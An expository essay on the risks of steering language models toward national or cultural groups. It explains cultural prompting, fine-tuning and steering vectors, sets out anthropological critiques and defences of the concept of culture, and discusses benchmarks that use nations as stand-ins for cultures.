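# Risks of steering language models toward essentialized social categories

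## How a model is steered toward a group

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and writes new text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. Group steering is any method that makes the model's output reflect a named nation, culture or identity group. Developers use it to adapt output for users in different countries, and social scientists use it to simulate survey respondents. Critics object that the output may caricature the group, making it look more distinctive than it is and its members more alike than they are. They also object that steering can essentialize the group by treating its members as if they shared an underlying nature that explains what they are like.

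*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025) gives side-by-side examples of the main methods. The researchers asked a model to invent a new holiday and describe how people celebrate it. Without steering, it produced Global Story Sharing Day, on the last Saturday of August, when people meet in parks, libraries and online to tell anecdotes and folk tales. When the prompt stated an American context, the model produced Luminescence Day, a lantern picnic under the first full moon of autumn, described in the voice of an excited friend. For the third answer, the researchers left the country out of the prompt and used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to push it toward America. The model then produced National Gratitude Day, a holiday much like Thanksgiving but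 a few weeks earlier, on the first Monday in November, with feasts, barbecues, volunteer work and thank-you cards.

A request for a recipe for "a local dish" had a similar result. The unsteered model gave a Tuscan bread soup. With the American context in the prompt it gave shrimp and grits, and with the vector it gave Texas chili. The last two answers aren't mistakes, but each uses one region's dish to represent a whole country.

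People steer models toward a group because unsteered output leans toward English-speaking countries, above all the United States and Britain in the measurements of Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. Often the model has local knowledge but does not use it. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answered orange. When they named Japan in the question, it answered green, the color of the usual Japanese pumpkin. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, point to other users who must write in English at work but would rather not sound as if they held American values.

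### Prompts, languages and further training

The easiest method is cultural prompting, which puts the group into the prompt. A user may write "I live in Turkey", tell the model to answer as a person from Turkey, or ask for something aimed at a Turkish reader. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) used the last approach in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. They asked five models for children's stories on 125 topics, each for a child of one of 193 nationalities. To find what the nationality had changed, they ranked words by how strongly each was associated with one nationality, then deleted them from the top down until a trained classifier could no longer tell the nationalities apart. This required deleting 9 to 17 percent of the vocabulary. The remaining text shared more long word sequences across nationalities than the original stories did.

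Bhatt and colleagues wrote two versions of a story about honesty to illustrate this kind of localization. Mark stops for coffee in Chicago after baseball practice in one version, and Biren stops for tea in Bangalore after cricket in the other. In both, the boy walks back to return the extra change. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found the same pattern in stories by GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The stories mostly shared one plot and used stock symbols to represent each country, such as fjords for Norway.

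A demographic profile gives the model more information by listing attributes such as age, education and religion, and the model answers as the person they describe. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) orders prompts by how much guidance they give. A generic prompt asks for a human answer without naming a country. A country prompt names one and leaves the rest to the associations the model learned in training. A profile then adds either social attributes or a description of the person's values. Only the guidance changes between prompts, while the survey question and its answer scale stay fixed.

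A user can also steer a model toward a group by writing in the group's language, without mentioning the group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested this in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, using the World Values Survey, an international survey repeated since 1981 that is now the usual human benchmark for models. Its seventh wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, and its questionnaires already exist in more than 50 languages. The researchers asked models what share of people would choose each answer, and scored the match with the real shares from 0 to 1. Switching from English to the local language improved the match in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons.

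For China, the average score across models was 0.812 with English prompts and no steering. Writing the prompts in Chinese raised it to 0.837, telling the model in English to pretend to be Chinese raised it to 0.836, and doing both raised it to 0.859. But GPT-5, the strongest performer overall, gained almost nothing from the change of language once it had the instruction (0.895 in English, 0.898 in Chinese), and its English and German scores for Germany were practically identical.

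Other evidence on language is mixed. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which asked models how appropriate people in different societies find everyday behavior, reports that local-language prompts reduced the error by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on the rating scale. *Which India Survives Translation* (2026) cites an annotation study of 540 stories in which the English stories had more culturally specific content than those in Indian languages. Tao and colleagues also note that Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many countries with different values, so language alone doesn't show which country the user means.

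Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on text or survey answers from the group. The model then tends to respond more like the group in every conversation, without being instructed to. Tao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning improves the match with local values. Their examples are a Swedish version of GPT from the organization AI Sweden and a Japanese model that Japan's government began to develop. They caution that few groups can afford a model of their own.

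### Steering vectors

A steering vector works on the model while it is writing. The model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that several of these studies use, has 42 layers. The list as it stands after a given layer is the hidden state. To build the vector, a researcher runs pairs of prompts that differ only in the group cue, such as "I live in Turkey", and records the hidden state at one layer each time. If *a*⁺ is the hidden state with the cue and *a*⁻ the one without it, then for *n* pairs

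*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻)

This is the average activity with the cue minus the average activity without it. During generation the researcher replaces the hidden state *h* at that layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α is the strength.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two prompts with the cue give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). The same prompts without the cue give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (2, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (3, −1). Later, the model is writing about something else and its hidden state is (1, 4). Adding the vector at strength α = 1 gives (4, 3). At α = 2 the result is (7, 2), and its first number is higher than in either prompt with the cue. A large α can therefore push the hidden state beyond anything that naming the country produced, which is one reason Khanuja and colleagues warn that over-steering could produce caricatures.

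What a steering vector represents depends largely on what the researcher subtracts. Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted prompts with no cultural context. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses a vector as a baseline for its own method, and contrasts a person from the country who holds a given value with someone who holds the opposite values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out countries and pairs the same dilemma with two opposed choices, so the vector represents a value rather than a nation.

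Khanuja and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the hidden state as a large set of more readable features, such as one for olive oil and one for tea. They average the features over sentences about the target country, subtract the average for all the other countries, and translate the difference back into a steering vector. The vector therefore encodes how the country differs from the others rather than what the country is like. Their made-up illustration shows a side effect of this that they do not mention. Japan scores 1.67 on tea, the United States 0 and Britain 5. The average of the other two is 2.5, so Japan's tea entry is −0.83, and steering toward Japan would push the model away from tea, although the Japanese in the example drink it.

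The researcher must also choose the layer and the strength, and the results are sensitive to both. *Same Values, Different Languages* (2026), which steers toward a list of Chinese social values, found that scores dropped sharply once the strength passed 1. Veselovsky and colleagues mostly used a strength of 2. These figures are not directly comparable because the vectors differ in length, so each study has to search for its own setting. Khanuja and colleagues tried four strengths per country and kept the smallest that got a higher cultural score than a prompt naming the country, without making the prose worse. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a competition on cultural knowledge, found that steering helped at some layers and hurt at others, with an average gain of less than half a percentage point.

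Even a well-tuned vector can steer a model toward a nearby culture instead of the intended one. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for a traditional dance, their Bangladeshi vector produced bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India, and their Turkish vector produced the dabke of Lebanon and Syria.

### An early broad test of cultural prompting

Later work on cultural prompting most often starts from the study by Tao and colleagues. The study's later version covers five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all now several generations old. For human responses, it uses the World Values Survey and its European sister survey, which together gave usable data for 107 countries and territories.

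The comparison uses the Inglehart-Welzel map, which reduces ten of the survey's questions to two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and sexual minorities, gender equality and care for the environment. The other runs from traditional values to secular values, which give less weight to religion, authority and the traditional family. Each country is a point on the map. Tao and colleagues asked each model the same ten questions, placed its answers on the map, and measured the straight-line distance to every country.

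The researchers told each model that it was an average human being born and living in a given country. Across all countries, the mean distance between GPT-4o's answers and the country's fell from 2.42 without steering to 1.57 with it. On the three newest models, the match improved for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but steering worsened the match for some countries it had already matched closely. Its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48.

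Newer models show the same pattern. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 a similar instruction for six countries. Naming a country clearly changed the model's output but did not reliably bring it closer to that country. On the paper's own scale, the Japanese prompt cut the model's distance from Japan from 252 to 98, but the French prompt raised its distance from France from 153 to 209 and left it only 60 from the United States. The model also came closer to China when it played an Indian (134) than when it played a Chinese person (180).

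### How much the wording matters

All these results depend on how the researcher phrases the prompt. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", to guard against this and found no systematic pattern among them. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with open models. But swapping synonyms is a mild test. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which examines how unreliable such evaluations are, reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model replied with a number or the full text. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased a political questionnaire in each of its languages. Answers to the original and paraphrased versions stayed strongly related, and the differences between languages persisted, but a single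 model's position on a single axis could shift substantially.

The model's answers also depend on which group the prompt names. Most of the human respondents in the study of everyday norms were students, so the researchers also asked GPT-5 about students in each society instead of people in general. For the average scenario, the two sets of estimates correlated at only .73 across societies.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic comparison of prompts for demographic profiles in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They combined three ways of assigning the role (addressing the model as the person, describing the person in the third person, or staging an interview) with three ways of signalling identity (a name such as "Ms. Garcia", a plain description such as "a Hispanic woman", or a form-like entry such as "a person of gender female"). They tested all nine combinations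 on five open models and 15 groups defined by ethnicity and gender. The interview format and the names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions and a closer match with American survey opinion. Since phrasing changes how a model portrays the same group, a caricature may be due partly to the prompt as well as to the model.

Which prompt is better depends on the measure. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared a casual profile that addresses the model as "you" with a formal one laid out like a survey record. It found that a prompt change can make the model agree with more of the real respondents while making the overall distribution of answers less accurate. For example, suppose 60 percent of a group say yes to a question. A model that answers yes for every member is right for 60 percent of them, but its answers leave out the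 minority entirely. If it instead answers yes at random 60 percent of the time, it reproduces the split on average but is right for only 52 percent of members.

### Three questions often run together

The distance on Tao and colleagues' map does not show whether a steered model caricatures a group, because a complaint of caricature combines several questions that need different evidence.

A steered model can exaggerate the differences between groups. If 60 percent of people in one country and 50 percent in another favor a policy, and the steered model reports 90 and 20, it has turned a gap of 10 points into one of 70. The opposite error, convergence, would be to report 55 for both. Measuring only the distance between the model's answers and the true figures doesn't show whether the model exaggerated the gap or shrank it.

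A model may also portray a group's members as too alike. For example, real respondents may spread over a ten-point scale around an average of 6, while the model gives every simulated respondent a 6. A map with one point per country cannot detect this uniformity, because the average is correct. Tao and colleagues even asked for an "average human being" in their prompt. Exaggeration and uniformity together make a caricature, but a model can produce either without the other.

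A model's score against survey data doesn't measure whether the category itself is sound. Khanuja and colleagues concede that using countries to stand for cultures "inevitably flattens intra-country diversity and risks essentializing identity". Even if a model reproduced India's survey averages and the full spread of opinion around them, its user would still have to decide whether "Indian" was the right category to ask for.

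## Culture as a bounded whole, and the anthropologists who rejected it

Whether "Indian" is a sound category for steering a model depends partly on what a culture is, which anthropologists have debated since the nineteenth century. Many once assumed that each people has a single, coherent culture that lasts for generations and is separate from the cultures of neighboring peoples. Most now reject that view, but they disagree about whether to abandon the word "culture" too.

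### Why anthropologists wanted the concept

In 1871, Edward Tylor gave the founding definition of culture as "that complex whole" of knowledge, beliefs, arts, morals, law, customs and other habits that a person acquires as a member of society. The idea that culture is acquired proved useful for arguing against racial explanations, but most of the later problems with the definition came from describing culture as a whole.

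Anthropologists of Tylor's generation ranked societies by stages of development. Brumann (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Culture*, recalls that Lewis Henry Morgan thought a society couldn't form a state without ironworking and a phonetic alphabet. The Aztecs and Maya formed states without iron, and the Inca without an alphabet. In the United States, Franz Boas and his students dropped such rankings and wrote about cultures in the plural. In 1912, after measuring immigrants and their children, Boas reported that even head shape, which racial scientists treated as a fixed inheritance, changed with people's surroundings. His students Margaret Mead and Ruth Benedict persuaded a wide public that upbringing shapes personality. Brumann considers this a major achievement for a small discipline at a time when scientific racism still had followers.

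Lila Abu-Lughod wrote the best-known attack on the concept of culture, "Writing Against Culture" (1991), which she revised for a Spanish edition, *Escribir contra la cultura* (2012). She grants that the concept has advantages over race. People learn a culture and can change it, whereas racial theorists treated human differences as natural and innate. Because there can be any number of cultures, the concept doesn't lead to ranking as easily as the older contrast between civilization and barbarism did.

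But as Barth (1969) observed in *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries*, nearly all anthropological reasoning also assumed that the world consists of distinct groups of people, each sharing a culture. People could then say "it's their culture" to cut off further questions, much as they had said "it's their race."

### Abu-Lughod's case against culture

Abu-Lughod's central claim is that anthropologists help to produce the differences they describe. Sheedy (2023), in the profile *Lila Abu-Lughod*, quotes her shortest version of it: "Culture is the essential tool for making other." Anthropology developed as the study of non-Western people by Westerners, at a time when the West dominated those people. In her view, anthropologists who explain such people's conduct by their culture make the separation between "us" and "them" seem self-evident, and they hide the unequal relation between the two.

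She traces the problem to generalization. An anthropologist talks to a limited number of people, who disagree, have doubts and change their minds, and then writes that "the Nuer" or "the Balinese" do this and believe that. This leaves out the disagreements and the dates, so the group looks coherent and timeless. Once its members look alike, it's easier to think of them as a discrete unit, essentially different from the writer's own people. On her account, the uniformity in a caricature makes it easier to exaggerate the difference between groups.

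Abu-Lughod takes her evidence from two kinds of anthropologist who don't fit the division between self and other. The first is the feminist anthropologist. Feminists had set out to let women speak for themselves, but lesbians, African American women and others then objected that the "woman" who spoke was white, middle-class and heterosexual. Abu-Lughod concludes that any identity defined against an opposite, such as women as opposed to men, suppresses other differences among the people it covers.

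The other is what she calls the "halfie", a person whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, education abroad or parentage. A halfie who studies her own relatives' community is both observer and observed, and colleagues worry that she can't get enough distance. Abu-Lughod replies that every anthropologist has a position in relation to the people they study. A French anthropologist in Algeria during the war of independence had one too, but was less likely to be questioned about it. Halfies also answer to two audiences, since educated members of the community read what they write.

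These cases show that people draw the line between self and other and that some people live on both sides of it, but not that the people on either side have nothing in common. Abu-Lughod says her argument is about structure and power rather than the experience of halfies, so it doesn't depend on how many halfies there are.

She also thinks that a flattering portrait of a group can still be essentialist. Gandhian appeals to a spiritual India against a materialist West turned a colonial stereotype into a compliment, but left the supposed difference as rigid as before. She finds the same pattern in feminists who celebrated nurturing and closeness to the body as "women's culture". She concedes that such portraits may give people a sense of unity in a political struggle, but argues that they hide how each side came to define itself against the other, how much the members of a group differ, and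 how their experience has changed over time.

### Her three alternatives

Abu-Lughod proposes three ways to write against culture. One is to replace the word with terms that imply less coherence. "Practice", which she takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, draws attention to strategies, improvisation and misunderstandings. "Discourse" lets an anthropologist describe several competing ways of talking within one community.

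Abu-Lughod's own fieldwork led her to that second term. Sheedy reports that she began working with the Awlad 'Ali Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert in 1978. In conversation they spoke the language of honor and modesty, but in short lyric poems, women and young men expressed vulnerability and attachment. Abu-Lughod found that these two ways of talking contradicted each other, yet the same individuals used both in different contexts. Their talk about death was also divided, but by gender. Men were associated with an Islamic discourse about God's will and women with ritual laments, and the contrast helped to justify men's power over women. This is better evidence against a coherent culture than anything she draws from halfies, because the contradiction is part of the ordinary life of people whom outsiders would consider typical.

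A second strategy is to study connections, such as how the people an anthropologist writes about came to deal with traders, missionaries, aid workers and tourists, and what allows the anthropologist to be there. Her example is the anthropologist Sidney Mintz's work on sugar, which follows one commodity through Europe and other parts of the world and so has no natural reason to stop at the edge of a culture.

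Abu-Lughod's third alternative is the "ethnography of the particular". An ethnography is a written account of a people based on fieldwork. Instead of saying that a group practices polygamy, the anthropologist describes how one man and his three wives, whom Abu-Lughod had known for a decade, live in such a marriage, including what they remember, argue about and do. Such accounts show people who work within established terms but dispute what is happening to them. Abu-Lughod hoped they would complement other kinds of anthropology rather than replace them. The story of one household can refute the claim that everyone in a place lives the same way, but it can't show how common that household's arrangement is.

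### Places, boundaries and groups

Gupta and Ferguson (1992), in *Beyond "Culture"*, criticize the habit of assigning each culture a place. On a school map, every country has its own color, and it seems natural that France is where the French live and have French culture. People therefore attach the word "culture" to the names of states without thinking, as when a tourist goes to Thailand to experience "Thai culture". Survey researchers have since measured how much values vary within countries, but Gupta and Ferguson object to treating the country as the unit of culture without examining that choice.

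The idea that each culture has its own territory fails for people who cross borders. Gupta and Ferguson ask what "the culture" is of farm workers who spend half of each year in Mexico and half in the United States. The idea also fails within a single neighborhood. They quote a young white reggae fan, half Scottish and half Irish, from Balsall Heath in Birmingham, who grew up among Pakistani, African and Jamaican neighbors and says there is no such thing as England any more. They argue that "subculture" and "multiculturalism" don't solve the problem, because both terms keep the idea of distinct cultures and only place more of them in the same territory.

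Gupta and Ferguson's longest example concerns the !Kung, San-speaking people of the Kalahari desert. Marjorie Shostak's *Nisa* (1981), a widely admired life history of one !Kung woman, presents them as one of the last traditional societies of hunters and gatherers. In Shostak's account, they had no contact with farming and herding peoples until the 1920s and remained largely isolated until the 1960s. Gupta and Ferguson contrast this account with research Edwin Wilmsen published in 1989. He found that San-speaking people had dealt with other groups for as long as there is any evidence, had often kept cattle, and had become an underclass in a regional economy. The category "Bushman/San" was barely half a century old. The conservatism of San-speaking people, which anthropologists had taken for the survival of an ancient way of life, resulted from how Botswana and Namibia had absorbed them.

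*Nisa* also suggests a limit to Abu-Lughod's third remedy, because detail about an individual doesn't prevent essentialism if readers take that individual as typical of a group. Shostak wrote about a particular woman in the woman's own words, but according to Gupta and Ferguson, she still used her to represent a type.

Wilmsen's findings are strong evidence against isolation and great age, but much weaker evidence against difference, which he explains rather than denies. Gupta and Ferguson don't treat attachment to place as an illusion either, and they note how much the idea of a homeland has meant to Palestinians and to anticolonial movements. They do reject the belief that peoples started out separate and only later came into contact.

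Barth had reached a related conclusion two decades earlier. He wrote that the standard definition of an ethnic group had four parts: the group largely reproduces itself biologically, shares basic values, communicates mainly within itself, and has members who identify themselves, and are identified by others, as a distinct category. He objected that this definition begs the critical questions. It assumes that groups stay distinct because they are isolated and different, which leaves unexplained how they stay distinct when they meet every day. Barth made membership the central feature and studied how people maintain the boundary between groups.

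Fieldwork by Barth's colleague Gunnar Haaland in Darfur, in western Sudan, gave Barth his model case. Some of the Fur, who are settled farmers, took up cattle herding and became Baggara, who are nomads. As Eriksen and Jakoubek recount in *Ethnic groups, boundaries and beyond*, this prompted Barth to ask how the boundary between the two groups lasted even though people crossed it. His approach also explains why a few conspicuous signs can mark a group without describing how its members live. In the story about the boy from Bangalore, a reader can learn from the tea and cricket which side of a boundary he is on, but very little else about him.

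Roger Keesing, in "Theories of Culture Revisited" (1994), observed that anthropologists still talked as if "a culture" could act, or as if it were the people themselves. He thought this led almost inevitably to essentialism, in which a culture becomes a thing inside its members that explains what they do. He also suspected that anthropologists overstated how alien other peoples are because the discipline rewarded exotic findings. Keesing was not a postmodernist, and Brumann lists him among the critics who were staunch realists.

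The sociologist Rogers Brubaker made a similar point about groups in "Ethnicity without Groups" (2002). He used "groupism" for the tendency to treat ethnic groups as sharply bounded, internally uniform things that act, want and fight. A category is a label that people or officials apply. It may never produce a group in the full sense, meaning one with some solidarity and capacity to act together. Solidarity can rise during a conflict and then fade, while the label stays the same. A census category therefore doesn't establish that there is a group whose voice a model could reproduce.

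### The defenders

Robert Brightman's "Forget Culture" (1995) argued that the critics had invented the concept they were attacking, by picking out the passages in which earlier anthropologists wrote about seamless and unchanging wholes and ignoring the rest. Some of the older literature supports him. Robert Lowie, a student of Boas, called civilization a "thing of shreds and patches" in 1920. Edward Sapir, another student of Boas, recalled in 1938 his shock at a nineteenth-century report on the Omaha people of Nebraska, in which statements of Omaha belief or custom were followed by a note that Two Crows, an Omaha man, denied them. Sapir had come to think that anthropologists should study exactly this kind of disagreement. Brightman also doubted that replacing "culture" with words such as "practice" and "discourse" would help, since writers could use them to make the same generalizations.

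Brightman is right about what the older anthropologists said when they discussed the concept, but they wrote their ethnographies differently. Brumann, who is on Brightman's side of the debate, acknowledges that the classical practice was to play down variation and let "a kind of cultural average" stand for a whole society. Abu-Lughod objects mostly to that practice, so much of Brightman's reply does not answer her.

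Brumann first defended the concept in *Writing for Culture* (1999), which proposed keeping the word for the clusters of common concepts, emotions and practices that arise when people interact regularly. The definition doesn't require that everyone share everything, that the cluster be old, or that its members live in one country. Bakers and cyclists have cultures in this sense, as do the Japanese. Brumann's later encyclopedia entry gives the example that most Japanese greet each other differently than most Italians do. Anthropologists who give up the word "culture" still need another name for such differences.

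People belong to many such clusters at once. When Brumann did fieldwork in Kyoto, local architects told him they had trained in the modernist International Style and discovered traditional wooden houses only later. They renovated those houses with the same design software that architects elsewhere used. The city's planners knew more about German planning law than Brumann, a German, did. He compares culture to a toolbox that people choose from, not to a straitjacket. He also distinguishes culture from identity, because people may share a great deal without thinking of themselves as a group.

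If sharing is uneven, it should be possible to measure how uneven. Brumann recommends cultural consensus analysis, which the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. They asked people the same set of questions without assuming any correct answers. In the simplest version, each person *i* knows the locally agreed answer with probability *d*ᵢ and otherwise guesses among *L* options. Two people then give the same answer with probability

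*m*ᵢⱼ = *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ + (1 − *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ)/*L*

If the questions are yes-or-no and two people have *d* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, they both know the agreed answer 40 percent of the time. They match by luck on half of the remaining 60 percent, so they should agree on 70 percent of the questions. Researchers work backward from the observed agreement between every pair of people to estimate each person's *d*. They also check whether one set of agreed answers accounts for most of the pattern. If it doesn't, the people may hold two or more competing models or have no consensus at all. The method can therefore show that a supposed culture isn't there, at least for the subject of the questions. Researchers have applied it to the grouping of fish species, ideals of a good life and environmental values.

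The people with the highest *d* are the "cultural experts", those closest to the consensus. They are useful informants for a researcher who wants to learn the consensus, but a simulated population made up only of them would be far more uniform than the real one.

Historians showed in the 1980s that many supposedly ancient customs were recent inventions, and some scholars then dismissed peoples' claims to a distinct culture as political devices. In *Two or three things that I know about culture*, Marshall Sahlins (1999) objected that this explains away what people say about themselves. He preferred to speak of the inventiveness of tradition, because people use what they have inherited to meet new situations. In *Aspettando Foucault*, the Italian edition of a collection of his short pieces, he joked that historians called it the Renaissance when Europeans invented their traditions, but scholars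 call it decadence when other peoples do the same.

Sahlins (1999) also made an empirical argument, in *What Is Anthropological Enlightenment*. Theorists on both left and right had expected modern capitalism to dissolve indigenous ways of life, but he argued that the surviving victims of imperial capitalism had become neither all alike nor "just like us". This shows that differences can last through enormous pressure to converge, but not that any one way of life is internally coherent or has clear borders.

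Anthropologists have mostly sided with the critics in practice. Brumann reports that they are now much less likely to speak of culture or of particular cultures, and less inclined to debate the matter, though neighboring disciplines still use the term routinely. He also reports that indigenous peoples and other marginalized groups often rely on "having" a culture when they press their claims, which is awkward for anthropologists who deny that cultures exist.

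### One custom, described both ways

In an invented case, 70 of every 100 widows in one valley wear black for a year after their husband's death. Another 20 don't bother, and 10 refuse because nobody expects the same of widowers. In the next valley, 25 of every 100 widows wear black.

An old-fashioned ethnographer would write that the people of the first valley mourn in black for a year. Abu-Lughod would object that the sentence is false for 30 widows, leaves out an argument about men and women, and makes the custom sound eternal. Gupta and Ferguson would ask why the valleys differ. Perhaps women from the second valley work in a factory that requires uniforms, in which case the difference comes from a recent economy that connects the valleys rather than from two old traditions. Barth would ask whether people use the black dress to tell the valleys apart, since they could still tell them apart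 if everyone stopped wearing it.

Brumann can accept all of this and still point to the difference between 70 and 25. If the valleys have equally many widows, a widow in black has a 70/95, or about 74 percent, chance of coming from the first valley, so the category is informative. Even the 10 who refuse know, as the 70 do, what the black dress means and what people will think of a widow without it. Sahlins would add that the custom could be 30 years old and still belong to the valley.

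The two sides disagree about what a general statement does to its readers, not about the numbers. "Seventy of every 100 widows here wear black, and some object that widowers don't have to" avoids most of what Abu-Lughod complains of. But somebody still had to choose the valley as the unit to count in, and the sentence is still an outsider's summary of other people's lives.

A language model could fail in two ways in this case. It could make the group uniform by putting every widow from the valley in black. It could also get the frequency right, with the widow in black in 70 stories out of 100, but still leave out the argument if the other 30 widows never give a reason.

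### Which claims count against a single direction

A steering vector for a culture gives the model the same push whatever the topic. It works as intended only if members of the group differ on average from some comparison group, and differ in the same direction across the situations where the researcher uses the vector. The group doesn't need isolation, a long history, a homeland or unanimous agreement.

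If supposed members of a culture agreed with one another no more than with outsiders, that would count against the idea of culture as a bounded whole. The average difference between the groups would then be close to zero, or an accident of the researcher's choice of prompts.

Contradictory ways of talking, like those of the Awlad 'Ali, would also count against it. Suppose that, relative to the comparison group, everyday Bedouin talk is 2 points more guarded and Bedouin poetry is 2 points less guarded. With equal amounts of each, the average is 0, and the vector doesn't capture guardedness at all, even though these people are highly distinctive on that trait. With three conversations for every poem, the average is +1, and the vector would make poems more guarded when they should be less so. This isn't conclusive, because the model's later layers may turn the same vector into different output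 in a poem and in a conversation. A researcher could test this by building one vector from each kind of speech and checking whether the two point in the same direction.

The same holds for organized disagreement, such as that between men's and women's talk about death. A midpoint between two camps may describe nobody.

If the direction changes with the comparison, there may be a direction for every pair of groups but none for a culture on its own. With the made-up tea scores, for example, the steering vector pushed Japan away from tea only because the comparison included Britain.

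Other criticisms don't rule out a single direction. The 30 widows who don't wear black don't refute it, since a modest push could raise the share of stories with black dresses from 25 percent to 70. Halfies and the Fur who became Baggara don't refute it either, because a pattern can exist even if people move in and out of it or take part in several. A custom that is recent, or that arose from contact and unequal power, can still produce a consistent difference today. A vector will go out of date as customs change. The charge that such descriptions turn people into "others" is a reason not to use the vector, whether or not it works.

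Even a steering vector that works wouldn't show that a culture is a bounded whole. If Brumann is right that bakers and cyclists have cultures, a researcher could probably build a vector for bakers, but few people would conclude from it that bakers are a separate people with an unchanging way of life.

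## Nations as stand-ins for cultures

Researchers who steer language models use countries or languages as labels for cultures, mostly because survey data and test sets are sorted that way. Few of them would say that each nation has a single culture. The shortcut is reasonable if people in one country resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. Social scientists have measured these similarities and differences, but they disagree about what the measurements mean.

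### Eight languages, eight cultures

In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into eight models, one each for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish culture. To produce the training data, they had GPT-3.5 play both sides of a conversation. Lily, an English-speaking character, discusses a survey question with a delegate such as Abdul, who represents Arabic culture.

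The prompt gives Abdul his culture's answer to the survey question and tells him to keep to it. GPT-4 then extracts his opinions as general statements, such as "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success". If an opinion contradicts the survey answer, the software rewrites it and keeps the new version only if it agrees with that answer. The 41,000 training samples would not include an Arab who disagreed with it.

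In an appendix, Li and colleagues agree that language is only part of culture and cite scholars who describe cultural boundaries as fluid. They give three reasons for dividing cultures by language anyway: cultural boundaries can follow region, language or religion, so language is a reasonable choice; other researchers in the field do the same; and test sets exist for Arabic but not for Morocco or Jordan.

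The first reason would equally justify dividing by religion, and the second shows only that the practice is common. The lack of finer test sets is a real constraint, but it reflects the available data rather than culture, and it produces odd groupings. In its list of test sets, the paper assigns Arabic culture to the Middle East, which leaves out Morocco, and Spanish culture to Argentina, Mexico and parts of Latin America. It assigns Bengali culture to Bangladesh, although one of the Bengali test sets comes from Indian social media comments.

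The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 at detecting content such as hate speech and spam for five of the eight cultures. But a better hate-speech filter for Turkish doesn't show that Turkish speakers share one set of values. The researchers also had 24 people learn about a culture by chatting with a model. Those who used the fine-tuned models rated the experience 4.33 out of 5 on average, compared with 3 for GPT-4. Many complained that GPT-4 was vague and gave no clear opinions, even when prompted to act as a person from the culture. Clear opinions are easier to learn from, but a vague answer may be more accurate when a population is split.

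### Benchmarks that sort by country

The same labels appear in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* and found that most treat culture either as facts to recall, such as foods and holidays, or as preferences that a survey can measure. Fewer treat it as something people do in a particular situation, which is closer to how anthropologists now see it.

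The audit lists six recurring flaws, including the use of the nation-state as a proxy for culture, which it identifies in six benchmarks. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". Benchmarks may therefore merge several countries as well as treat each one as uniform. The audit probably undercounts the benchmarks with this flaw, because it describes NormAd as a test of everyday etiquette in 75 countries but does not mark it as using nations as proxies.

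Two of the other flaws make the problem worse. The paper's table has 21 rows, although the stated total is 20. In the table, 16 benchmarks let a few annotators stand for a whole group, and six treat the majority's judgment as the correct answer, so a member of the culture who disagreed would be marked wrong. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand and judged them qualitatively, so these counts illustrate the flaws but don't measure how common they are in the field.

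They would keep the nation as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties. A benchmark could then compare how people use an idea such as freedom or kinship in law, religion, activism and everyday talk.

According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, Naitian Zhou, David Bamman and Isaac Bleaman argue in *Culture Is Not Trivia* (2025) that relying on nationality and rigid surveys flattens identities that change and overlap. Mwesigwa writes in *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) that Zhou and his coauthors also find broad definitions of culture too constraining and want more attention to localization, which means making output fit a particular place.

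Mwesigwa also reports that most papers covered by recent reviews of the field use methods such as the World Values Survey or Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. In 1980 Hofstede published country averages from a survey of technology employees, scoring each country on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power as normal). Most of the argument over using nations as stand-ins for cultures concerns data of this kind.

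### Two kinds of variance

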